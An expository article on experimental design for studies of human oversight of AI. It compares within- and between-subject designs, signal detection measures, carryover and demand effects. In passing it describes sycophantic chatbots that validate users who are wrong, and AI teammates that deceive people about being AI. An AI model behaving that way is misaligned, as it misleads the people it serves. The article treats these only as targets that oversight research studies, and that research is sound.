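# Within-subject and between-subject designs in experiments on human oversight of AI

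## The two designs and what an oversight experiment measures

Human oversight of AI means checking an AI system's output and stepping in when something is wrong. Researchers test how well people do this by showing them AI outputs, some of them faulty, and recording which faults they catch. Often they also want to know whether an aid, such as a warning or a different interface, helps. They must then decide whether each participant works both with and without the aid, or under only one of these conditions. This choice can affect the result. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe comparisons from economics and psychology in which the two arrangements sometimes gave the same result and sometimes did not.

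An experiment might test whether a warning helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The research team collects answers from a chatbot and plants mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in some of them so that it knows which answers are wrong. Participants read the answers one at a time and flag any they think are wrong.

In one version of the experiment, every participant checks one batch of answers with no warning and another under a banner that warns of mistakes. Half of them get the banner first and half get it second, a precaution called *counterbalancing*. This version has a **within-subject design**, in which each participant goes through every condition and the team compares people with themselves. In the other version, a coin toss decides whether a participant gets the banner. This version has a **between-subject design**, in which each participant is randomly assigned one condition and the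 team compares groups.

A within-subject design compares people with themselves, which removes the large differences between careful and careless checkers, so it usually takes fewer participants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments on whether explanations help people use AI models, found that about 30% used within-subject designs, and that these were especially popular where participants needed scarce professional expertise. Economists have traditionally preferred between-subject designs, according to *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, which urges them to weigh both. Some reactions can be measured only once in each person. The textbook chapter *Types of experiment* gives the example of someone's reaction to the first tiger they see, and the first time a chatbot fools someone is arguably similar.

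A **mixed design** varies one factor within participants and another between them. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) used one in *Fakes of Varying Shades* to run a real version of the warning experiment. They randomly assigned 419 people to see chatbot answers with or without a tag saying that the answers might be inaccurate, so the warning varied between participants. Everyone rated the accuracy of 18 answers (six genuine, six with subtle fabrications and six with glaring ones), so the severity of the falsehood varied within participants.

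### Conditions and items

A *condition* is the treatment under test, here the warning or its absence. An *item* is one AI output that the participant judges. Almost every oversight study shows each person many items, some right and some wrong, whether that person gets one condition or several. So "within-subject" in a paper may describe the items, the treatment or both.

Two other experiments have nearly the same structure as the one by Nahar and colleagues, but the three designs are described very differently. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian high-school students a text about ChatGPT's workings and limits, and gave 17 others only the text's general introduction. All 36 then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four right and four wrong. Puppart and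 Aru call this an independent-group design with a single variable. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, told some of their 131 participants to stay sceptical of an AI's image classifications and gave the rest a more neutral briefing. They list a between-subject factor, the instruction, and a within-subject factor, whether the advice was correct. In all three experiments, each person saw both good and bad outputs but received only one version of the message, so the test of whether caution helps is between-subject.

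The label can mislead more seriously than that. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "within-subject study" in which 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The three "conditions" were types of item: correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and code with a blatant defect that failed them. Every participant had the same interface and instructions, and the experiment did not compare working with an oversight aid to working without one. The blatant defect comes close to being a treatment, since participants can tell from the failed check that something is wrong, but that signal comes with a different piece of faulty code. The design is good for studying which defects people miss, but it doesn't provide evidence on whether a within-subject test of a warning is trustworthy.

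Items can still distort results even when the two ideas are separated. In the same experiment, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, so a treatment that happened to fall on the easier task would look very effective. Earlier items can also affect responses to later ones, which is a form of carryover. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of designs that sample both people and the things they respond to, warns that the traditional analysis, which treats only the people as a sample, can seriously bias the test of an effect. An oversight experiment samples AI outputs as well as people, so a result from twenty outputs may partly reflect the particular outputs chosen.

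### Errors, sycophancy and deception

The faults that participants have to catch fall under three headings, and they need different answer keys.

An AI *error* is an output that is false or fails to do what the task required, whatever the reason. Scoring is easy because the experimenters either planted the error or checked the output against a known answer.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to flatter and agree with its users even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that people can miss it because of confirmation bias, their readiness to accept what they already believe. A sycophantic reply may also contain no false sentence. Taking the user's side is fine if the user was in the right, so an experiment that scores detection needs examples of both justified and unjustified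 agreement.

A false statement is not necessarily *deception*. Nahar and colleagues use intent to distinguish misinformation, which is false information that people pass on unwittingly, from disinformation, which is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. Whether a language model can intend anything is a hard question, but experimenters can avoid it by setting up a model to mislead participants or hide something from them. Such a model can deceive without making false claims about the task. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants had to judge which of their teammates were AI systems, so an AI teammate could deceive them about its identity even if everything it said about the task was true.

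### What people do, how they rate the AI and what they say they noticed

Experiments also differ in what they measure once the participant has seen the output. Experimenters can record what people do, such as flagging the output, correcting it or following its advice. They can ask people to rate the AI for trustworthiness, objectivity or quality. Or they can ask what people noticed. These measures often don't change together.

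Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Participants saw either no banner or one of three, ranging from a bare statement that the chatbot was AI to a warning that it might validate them when they were wrong and that this harms relationships. The plain sycophancy warning lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08, too small a change to distinguish from zero, and their willingness to repair the relationship did not reliably change either. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the warning worked. The belief and willingness measures are also survey answers, about the participant's own conduct, so they stand in for behaviour.

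The gap also appears in coding. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the checking they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

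People sometimes report noticing things that were never there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the participants who saw an AI label before a chat remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of the control group also remembered a label, although they had been shown none. The 97.8% may therefore overstate how many people noticed the label. But if an experiment doesn't ask what participants noticed, researchers can't easily tell a disclaimer that people read and dismissed from one that nobody read. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) had this problem, because its 52 respondents rated their trust in AI answers and the influence of a disclaimer, but the experiment did not directly measure whether they had read it.

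### Hits, false alarms and the warning

The control group with its imaginary label illustrates why, in any detection task, the number of things a person catches means little without the number of false alarms that person raises. The *hit rate* (H) is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags as wrong. The *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of correct outputs that the same person flags as wrong.

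Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, turns these two rates into two separate qualities. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account, and they include lie detection and factory inspection among its uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose that each output gives the checker some feeling that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger feeling on average, but the feeling varies, and some correct outputs look fishier than some wrong ones. The checker flags everything above a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average feeling for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. The *criterion*,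 c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The value of c is negative for a person who flags outputs readily and positive for one who is reluctant to flag them.

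Suppose the warning experiment uses 100 answers, 20 wrong and 80 right, and produces these results for an unwarned and a warned checker.

| | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Right outputs flagged (of 80) | 16 | 30 |
| Hit rate, H | 70% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 20% | 37.5% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −0.319 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.366 | 1.355 |
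| Criterion, c | 0.159 | −0.359 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 78 | 67 |

The warning is a success if measured by the hit rate but a failure if measured by the number of correct judgments, since the warned person gets eleven more answers wrong. Both results occur because sensitivity stays near 1.36 while the criterion drops by half a standard deviation, which means the warning made people more willing to flag answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

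The warned person catches three more errors but raises fourteen more false alarms, so the warning is still worthwhile if catching an error is worth about five needless checks, as it may well be in medicine. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm misses and false alarms do. They also note that a test that scores only hits gives higher scores to more suspicious participants. Participants need to know the error rate and the harms too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers cannot call people's decisions biased unless they gave those people enough information to work out the best decision. Only 10 of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that made such a claim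 had given participants enough information.

Hit rates alone would make two warnings tested in experiments look alike, but one of them also made people reject more correct AI output. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants detected 32% of subtle fabrications with the warning tag, up from 25% without it, and 57% of glaring ones, up from 48%. Their average accuracy rating for genuine answers was 3.98 out of 5 without the tag and 4.00 with it, so general wariness does not explain the gain. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students shown a cautionary text rejected 51% of wrong recommendations, up from 44% without it, but also 37% of right ones, up from 19%. Those group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.7 without the text and 0.4 with it. I would not rely on the exact figures, because with 36 students the rise in hits could easily be chance, though the rise in false alarms was statistically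 significant.

Peters and Scharlau found almost no difference between sceptical participants and the others. Sceptical participants rejected 56% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice, while the others rejected 54% and 14%.

In real experiments, too, the criterion can shift while sensitivity stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. People who got a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, but d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. A hit in that experiment meant correctly saying that a theme was present, not catching an AI error, so two papers that both report d′ may be measuring different abilities.

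d′ is independent of the criterion only if the feelings of wrongness follow normal curves with equal spread for right and wrong outputs. Graded ratings can test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no flags cannot. d′ also can't be calculated when someone catches every wrong output or none, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. With only four wrong outputs per person, as in the puzzle experiment, extreme scores are common and each person's d′ is very imprecise.

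The arithmetic is the same whether the table's two columns come from one person tested twice or from two people tested once, but what the columns mean depends on the design. Someone who has just finished the unwarned batch may bring old checking habits to the next one (carryover), may guess that the study is about the banner and flag more to oblige (a demand effect), or may judge the second batch against the first (a contrast effect). Experimenters therefore have to ask which of their measures (flags, ratings and reports of noticing) can change merely because a participant has seen more than one condition.

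## Carryover between conditions and the number of participants needed

Researchers risk letting one condition affect the next because comparing people with themselves takes far fewer participants. Suppose that N people take part in total and that their scores, such as the percentage of seeded errors each one catches, have variance σ². In a between-subject design, half of them work with the warning and half without it. Each group's average then has a variance of 2σ²/N. Subtracting one independent average from the other adds their variances, so the estimated effect of the warning has

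variance between subjects = 4σ²/N

In a within-subject design, everyone provides two scores and the team averages N differences. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the estimate has

variance within subjects = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

The correlation between participants' scores in the two conditions (ρ) is high when careful checkers do much better than careless ones in both. At ρ = 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference between conditions is a quarter as large in a within-subject design as in a between-subject design with the same total number of participants.

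The required sample size shrinks in about the same proportion. Suppose a team expects the warning to raise detection by half a standard deviation and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) if the effect is real. At ρ = 0.5, the team needs about 128 people for a between-subject design and about 34 for a within-subject design.

Part of that saving comes from having each of the 34 participants check two batches. If the between-subject participants also checked two batches, both under the same condition, the team would need just under 100 of them. The rest of the saving comes from removing differences between people, and it grows with longer sessions. In *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014) used figures from two field experiments to simulate studies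 of whether workers repay generous wages with extra effort. A between-subject design needed about 4 times as many people as a within-subject design with two work periods per person, and about 12 times as many with six. With noisier data, the ratios fell to about 3 and 6. More periods average out a person's short-term ups and downs but not the lasting differences between people, which only the within-subject design removes.

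### Few errors, yes-or-no answers and uneven items

Oversight experiments tend to have noisy data, because each person sees only a few seeded errors and either flags each one or doesn't. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch at most one in a batch of four about 31% of the time. This chance variation doesn't carry over to the next batch, so it lowers ρ. Yes-or-no flags also leave out how close each decision was, which a graded rating would capture.

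The table below assumes that people's long-run detection rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the warning changes everyone's rate by the same amount. The last two columns give the number of between-subject participants needed to match one within-subject participant.

| Seeded errors per batch | Correlation, ρ | If between-subject participants judge one batch | If they judge two |
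|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

So with one error per batch and equal work, the within-subject design saves less than a third of the participants. Correlations can be low in other fields too. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated a standardised covariance for 30 outcomes from published social-science studies and found a median of 0.27. This measure equals ρ when all the scores are equally variable, and at a value of 0.27 the earlier example needs about 48 people rather than 34.

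The within-subject design also loses some of its advantage if a warning helps with some errors more than others. The choice of errors then adds the same variance to both designs' estimates, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. Suppose detection scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, ρ is 0.5, and the warning's effect varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 128 people and 20 seeded errors, the variance of the within-subject estimate is 56% of the between-subject variance. It would be 25% if the warning helped equally with every error.

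A study with many participants can still depend on a small number of items. In the first experiment of *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 359 people checked an image classifier's output on 40 blurred photographs. The statistical model treated the photographs as a sample. The test of whether people did worse on the classifier's mistakes therefore had only 36 degrees of freedom (40 photographs minus the four categories they fell into), and another thousand participants would not have changed that number.

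### What carries over

Statisticians define carryover with *potential outcomes*, the scores a person would get under each possible treatment, including those the person never receives. In a between-subject warning experiment, each person has one potential score with the warning and one without. In a within-subject experiment, the score on the second batch can depend on the whole sequence of conditions, so each person has four potential second-batch scores: warned then warned, warned then unwarned, unwarned then warned, and unwarned then unwarned. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, define carryover as the difference between a person's second-batch score after a given sequence and the score the same person would have got if recruited for the second batch alone, and researchers can't observe both scores for the same person.

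Several processes can produce such a difference. With *practice*, people learn where a chatbot tends to go wrong and get better at checking, whether or not they see a warning. *Fatigue* makes them worse at checking. Either can also interact with the treatment. For example, people who see the warning first may check harder and so start the second batch more tired.

*Sensitisation* means that people respond more strongly to a treatment because they have seen it change. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the example of a study that varies the lighting in a workroom to see how it affects output. Workers who notice the light changing may form theories about its purpose and respond to those theories. Greenwald suggests changing the light too gradually for anyone to notice, or varying irrelevant things as a distraction. Neither method suits a warning that people are supposed to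 read, though a team could vary other parts of the screen.

The fourth process, *changed trust*, is more specific to AI. People who have just seen a system fail may check its next answers more closely, even in a condition meant to measure normal checking. Pesenti and colleagues tested this because Nourani and colleagues (2021) had found that people who saw an AI do well early came to rely on it too much, while people who saw early errors underrated it.

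Participants in one experiment saw a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm it or move it. The classifier was fictitious and was right 60% of the time overall, but some people saw most of its mistakes early and others saw them late. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the overlap between participants' own boxes and the classifier's was 19% for people who had seen the mistakes early and 24% for people who saw them late. The two groups' ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ.

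In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first session, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The team then told everyone that the classifier had been updated. The second session was identical for everyone, and the three groups agreed with the classifier at almost the same rate (63%, 62% and 61%). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

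This is encouraging for oversight experiments, which could present the second condition as a new version of the system. But these participants could look for the face themselves, so they had little need to rely on trust, unlike someone checking a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar subject. Announcing an update also wouldn't remove checking skills that participants learned in the first session.

### Why counterbalancing is not enough

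The usual precaution is counterbalancing, in which half the participants do the warned batch first and the other half do the unwarned batch first. If practice adds five points to everyone's second batch, it raises the warned and unwarned averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Carryover doesn't cancel when it is stronger in one order than in the other.

Suppose that in their first condition, people detect 40% of errors without a warning and 55% with one. People learn from the warning to check, so those who see it first still detect 52% of errors after it is removed. Starting without the warning does not affect how many errors people detect once they get it.

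| Order | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned, then warned | 40% | 55% |
| Warned, then unwarned | 55% | 52% |

The average is 55% with the warning and 46% without it, so the counterbalanced estimate is 9 points. This is the average of the 15-point difference in the first batch and the 3-point difference in the second. The first batch's difference is the warning's effect on people who have not seen it before.

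Liu and Zhang give the general formula. If τ is the true effect and δ is the *carryover gap* (the average carryover into the warned condition minus the average carryover into the unwarned condition), then

counterbalanced estimate = τ + δ/2

on average. Here δ is 0 − 12 = −12, and 15 − 6 = 9. If the people who started unwarned had also gained 12 points in their second batch, the gap would be zero and the estimate would be right. Counterbalancing therefore doesn't need carryover to be absent, only equal on average in the two orders.

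Carryover can also exaggerate an effect. People who lose the warning might take its absence as a sign that there are no errors and detect only 34% of them, fewer than people who never saw the warning. The second-batch difference is then 21 points and the counterbalanced estimate is 18. Ho and Min illustrate lopsided carryover with an imaginary opioid painkiller whose withdrawal causes severe pain. They conclude that a counterbalanced trial would make the drug look harmful, but the withdrawal pain occurs during the placebo period, so by their own definitions it makes the drug look better than it is.

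In the original example, carryover also removes much of the saving in participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the true effect of 15 points is half a standard deviation, for which 34 people gave 80% power. Carryover reduces the apparent effect to 9 points, so those 34 people give only about 40% power. The team would need about 90 people to get back to 80%, and their estimate would still be about 9 points instead of 15.

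Researchers sometimes separate the conditions with a *washout period*, a break long enough for the first treatment to wear off. This works for drugs, whose levels in the blood fall at a known rate. Greenwald points out that it works only if the effects are temporary. A participant who learns in the first condition that chatbots invent references will probably still know it in the second condition a week later.

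### What the first period can show

A *first-period analysis* uses only the first condition that each person met. This avoids carryover and gives the same result as a between-subject experiment would have. The estimate is less precise, however, because its variance is again 4σ²/N. In the example, where the standard deviation is 30 points and ρ is 0.5, the counterbalanced estimate is biased by 6 points but has less random error. Its total error (mean squared error) is lower in studies of up to about 75 people, and the first-period estimate does better in larger ones.

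The second period leaves behavior in the first unaffected only if participants don't anticipate it. If the consent form announces that a warning will appear halfway through, participants may become suspicious before they see it. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, the economist John List recommends revealing each stage only when participants reach it.

With only two orders, researchers cannot use the second period to measure how much carried over. Jiang and Ding (2025) prove in *Principled analysis of crossover designs* that, without assumptions about carryover, the first-period difference is the only weighted sum of the group averages that gives an unbiased estimate of the first-period effect, and that no weighted sum gives an unbiased estimate of the carryover. The 3-point difference in the second batch might mean that the warning still affects people who saw it earlier. It might equally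 mean that warnings stop working once people are tired, because the four averages would be the same in either case.

Adding two groups, one that always sees the warning and one that never does, resolves the ambiguity. The never-warned group and the warned-then-unwarned group both work on the second batch without a warning and after the same practice, so a difference between them (40% against 52%, if practice has no effect) must come from the earlier warning. But each group has only a quarter of the participants, so this estimate of carryover has twice the variance of a between-subject comparison that splits the same total into two groups.

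Ho and Min recommend a similar arrangement, *sequential randomisation*, in which researchers randomly assign each person to a condition again before the second period. They also describe a selective version for cases where one condition, such as a sugar pill, has no lasting effect. In the warning example, the team could randomly assign the people who began unwarned to a warned or an unwarned second batch and get a second comparison free of carryover.

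Jiang and Ding give a general method for analysing any such set of sequences. The analyst starts with one average for every sequence in every period and writes each assumption as an equation between averages. For example, "no carryover" makes the second-period averages equal for everyone in the same current condition. A *restricted weighted least squares* regression then fits the averages under those equations, giving less weight to noisier groups. If the groups and assumptions together are enough to determine the effect, the regression gives the most precise unbiased estimate of any weighted sum of the observed averages. Its standard errors are valid in large samples, though somewhat conservative, even when the regression describes people's behaviour poorly, but the estimate still depends on the assumptions about carryover.

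### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

For the common design with two orders, Liu and Zhang recommend a simpler regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × warned + β₂ × second batch + β₃ × (warned × second batch)

"Warned" and "second batch" are 1 if true and 0 if not. β₁ is the first-period effect, β₃ is the carryover gap and β₁ + β₃/2 is the counterbalanced estimate. In the example, these are 15, −12 and 9. The standard errors must account for the correlation between each person's two scores. A paired t-test gives the same estimate if equal numbers of people follow each order. Otherwise, the larger group gets more weight, and practice or fatigue can bias the estimate.

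Liu and Zhang show that it is a bad idea to use both periods just because a test finds no significant difference between β₃ and zero, partly because the test is weak. With equal groups and equal variances, the variance of β₃ is 8σ²(1 + ρ)/N, which at ρ = 0.5 is three times the variance of the first-period effect. A high correlation makes a within-subject design more attractive but weakens its carryover test. In the example, a study of 34 people has about a 10% chance of detecting the 12-point gap. An 80% chance requires about 590 people, while a first-period analysis needs only 128 to detect the warning's effect, so a study large enough to rely on the carryover test wouldn't need the second period.

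Choosing the analysis by the result of the carryover test can also lead the analyst to report an unusually inaccurate estimate. Even when carryover does not differ between the two orders, the test is significant 5% of the time. This happens when the estimates from the two periods disagree by chance, often because the first-period estimate is unusually far from the truth. The analyst then discards the second period and reports the first-period estimate, with a confidence interval that ignores how the estimate was chosen.

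Liu and Zhang calculated the consequences for a survey experiment in which 453 people gave their views on spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. After a carryover test, it did so 92.4% of the time when there was no gap, and as little as 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points on the three-point scale. Liu and Zhang build on a 1989 paper by the statistician P. R. Freeman, who thought the two-step procedure was too misleading to use in clinical trials.

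Larger samples help only because the test eventually detects the gap, and the analyst then uses only the first period's data. If the analyst always uses both periods, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, τ + δ/2.

Comparing the estimates from the two periods by eye has similar limits. Ho and Min regard a large discrepancy as a useful warning sign, but chance alone can produce one, and the estimates may be similar only because biases offset each other.

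### Reporting how much carryover a conclusion survives

Liu and Zhang's alternative to the test is a *sensitivity analysis*, which works out how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn a significant result. If t is the counterbalanced estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest such gap, as a multiple of the estimate, is

2(1 − 1.96/|t|)

at the 5% level. Suppose 128 people take part in the version of the example where losing the warning seems like an all-clear. The estimate is 18 points, its standard error is about 2.65 and t is about 6.8. The formula gives 1.42, so it would take a gap of about 26 points to make the result insignificant. The actual gap is 6 points. The conclusion that the warning helps is therefore safe, even though 18 points overstates the true effect of 15.

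This protects only the conclusion about the effect's direction, and the formula applies to gaps that inflate the estimate. In the original example, carryover shrank the effect from 15 points to 9. A reader could still trust that the warning helped, but a company weighing the warning's benefit against its cost would be using an estimate that is 40% too low.

The threshold is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how large gaps usually are. Liu and Zhang estimated them in eight papers with significant results, mostly on political attitudes and persuasion. With each paper weighted equally, the gap averaged 0.35 times the estimate, while the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 1.17 times the estimate. In five of the eight papers, carryover had on average made the effect look smaller. The 12-point gap in the worked example is 1.33 times the estimate, which is large by comparison.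 But survey experiments may be a poor guide to oversight experiments, because a warning that teaches people how to check could have a more lasting effect than a reworded question does.

Researchers also have to argue from the task that carryover is likely to be similar in both orders. This is plausible when the conditions are two colour schemes showing the same confidence score. It is much less plausible when one condition explains how chatbots fail and the control condition doesn't, because participants who get the explanation first can't unlearn it.

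### Which setting the experiment should resemble

Greenwald disputes the assumption made so far that the first-period effect is the true effect, which a within-subject design may miss. He argues that a person who receives only one treatment still receives it in a context, namely repeated exposure to that treatment and nothing else.

His example is an experiment on how quickly people react to a signal after waits of different lengths. Expectation affects the results in both designs. When each person experiences all the waits in random order, reaction times depend on when people have come to expect the signal, and when each person experiences only one wait, they learn its length and are ready when it ends.

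In a between-subject experiment, participants in the warning group may see a warning banner above every answer and soon stop reading it. The result is the effect of a permanent banner, which may poorly predict the effect of one that appears only on risky answers.

Greenwald concludes that the design should resemble the setting researchers want to learn about. People meet trustworthy and untrustworthy sources side by side in a newspaper, so he thinks a within-subject design may suit research on how credibility affects persuasion. Patients rarely receive two rival therapies for a phobia, so he prefers a between-subject design for comparing them. By this reasoning, a within-subject design suits a study of reviewers who switch all day between AI tools with and without warnings, while a between-subject design suits a study meant to help a company choose one interface for all its staff.

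Greenwald considers a between-subject design necessary for measuring a treatment's effect on people with minimal practice, because participants in a within-subject study have already had some practice by the second condition. To measure the effect on experienced people, he suggests training participants until they stop improving and then giving them the treatments in counterbalanced order. Researchers could use this approach with professional code reviewers, but they would need a between-subject design to study people's first encounter with a deceptive chatbot.

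Carryover can justify a between-subject design even when a within-subject design would be realistic. Children watch a mixture of violent and peaceful television, but Greenwald accepts that researchers might show each child only one programme, because the effect of one programme could otherwise persist while they were testing the next.

List favors within-subject designs because they need fewer participants and provide more information. A between-subject experiment gives the average effect, while a within-subject experiment can also show how the effect varies between people. For example, in his own field experiment, men and women bargained with sports card dealers for the same goods. In an excerpt covering six dealers, the women's average price was $1.67 higher than the men's when only each dealer's first offer was counted. With both offers from every dealer, the average difference was $10.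 Three dealers had quoted the woman more, two had quoted the same price and one had quoted her less. An oversight experiment could likewise show whether a warning helps everyone a little or a few people a lot, but it would need many seeded errors per person, because with four errors per batch most of the apparent variation would be due to chance.

Both designs need random assignment, participants who actually receive their assigned condition, and outcomes for everyone. List adds three requirements for within-subject designs:

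- *Balanced panel*: everyone stays for every period. If the warning makes checking so tedious that impatient people leave, the later comparison covers only the patient.
- *Temporal stability*: outcomes don't change merely because time has passed. Counterbalancing can deal with a change that affects both conditions equally.
- *Causal transience*: a person's response depends only on the current treatment, not on earlier or later ones.

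The third is usually the hardest to meet. It is also stricter than Liu and Zhang's condition, which allows carryover if it is equal on average in the two orders.

List sorts within-subject experiments by which requirement is in doubt. In an *overt* design, participants notice the treatments change, which threatens causal transience. An *epochal* design puts a long gap between treatments, which threatens temporal stability. In one of his examples, researchers measured what shoppers would pay to offset carbon emissions and surveyed them again 10 to 11 months later, when their circumstances or views might have changed. A gap that long would be a bigger problem in research on AI, since participants would probably have used several new models in the meantime.

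List recommends a within-subject design without reservation only when it is a *stealth* design, where people don't notice the treatments. The card dealers met so many customers that one more man or woman was unremarkable. A company could come close to this by varying the share of seeded errors among the AI outputs that its reviewers already check. Warnings work only if people notice them, so within-subject experiments on warnings are overt, and he advises great care before choosing an overt within-subject design.

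## Demand effects: participants who guess what is being tested

Participants who notice a warning appear halfway through a study may work out what the study is for. A *demand effect* occurs if they then change their behaviour to fit what they think the researchers want. The idea goes back to *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), which used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey a hypothesis to a participant. These cues include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself.

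Orne was studying hypnosis and wanted a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotised would refuse it. In one attempt, people were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. The experimenter took away their watches and said he would return eventually. They were still working when he gave up five and a half hours later. In a later version, people had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also kept going for hours. They had evidently invented a purpose for the work, because afterwards they described it as an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, so this is weak evidence of how common such obedience is. Orne thought that volunteers generally want to be a "good subject", someone who helps science by confirming the hypothesis.

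Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines demand effects as changes in behaviour due to cues about what behaviour is appropriate, and he separates purely cognitive demand from social demand. In the warning experiment, cognitive demand would arise if a participant took the banner to mean that the job had changed from reading answers to looking for errors. Social demand would arise if the participant flagged more answers to please the researchers, believing they wanted the banner to work. Clearer instructions might correct the misunderstanding, but they wouldn't stop participants from wanting to please the researchers.

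An experiment on AI advice shows why the distinction is useful. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people classify 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. Everyone knew that a short video call would follow, and half also knew that a researcher would use the call to compare their reliance on the AI with other people's. Almog gave each participant only one condition because seeing both might have changed their idea of what the task was about. He kept the social pressure of being watched because he wanted to measure its effect. The control group switched to the AI's answer in 44% of rounds, and the watched group's rate was 4.5 percentage points lower. Final accuracy was 80.9% in the control group and 78.2% in the watched group.

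### From noticing a change to biasing a result

The usual case against within-subject designs depends on four claims:

1. Changing something in front of participants shows them what the researchers are varying.
2. From this, participants infer which result the researchers expect.
3. They change their behaviour to produce that result.
4. The measured effect is therefore larger than the true one.

Within-subject participants who work both with and without a warning banner can hardly miss the change. Orne remarked that if people take a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" knows that the experimenter expects a difference. A between-subject participant has far fewer clues. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) point out in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that such a person has to work out which part of the survey is the experiment and what the other groups are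 seeing.

But researchers can make a within-subject factor less conspicuous. Zizzo recommends obscuring an experiment's purpose without lying about it. Political scientists do something similar in *conjoint* experiments, where people choose between options, such as two candidates, that differ in many ways at once, so that no single difference stands out. An oversight team could likewise vary the topic, length and layout of AI answers along with the confidence score whose effect it wants to measure, though a warning is harder to disguise.

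Participants who notice what changes may still not know what the researchers hope to find. One may assume that the banner should make people catch more errors. Another may suspect that the study tests whether warnings put people off good answers, and so flag fewer answers. Orne expected ambiguous cues to produce many different guesses and no clear-cut result, so demand effects would add more noise than bias. A warning leaves less room for different guesses than a comparison of two ways to display confidence.

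Orne also doubted that people always act on a correct guess. He suspected that cues have most influence when they convey the purpose without being obvious, and that people who become fully conscious of it may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) tested for such a reversal with about 1,000 online workers. The workers either divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger or decided how much of a dollar to put into a risky investment. They then repeated the task after reading that they would do the researchers a favour by choosing a higher amount, or a lower one, than they normally would. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved the opposite way. Open defiance was therefore rare, but people who grant an explicit favour may not make the same effort to support a purpose they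 have only guessed.

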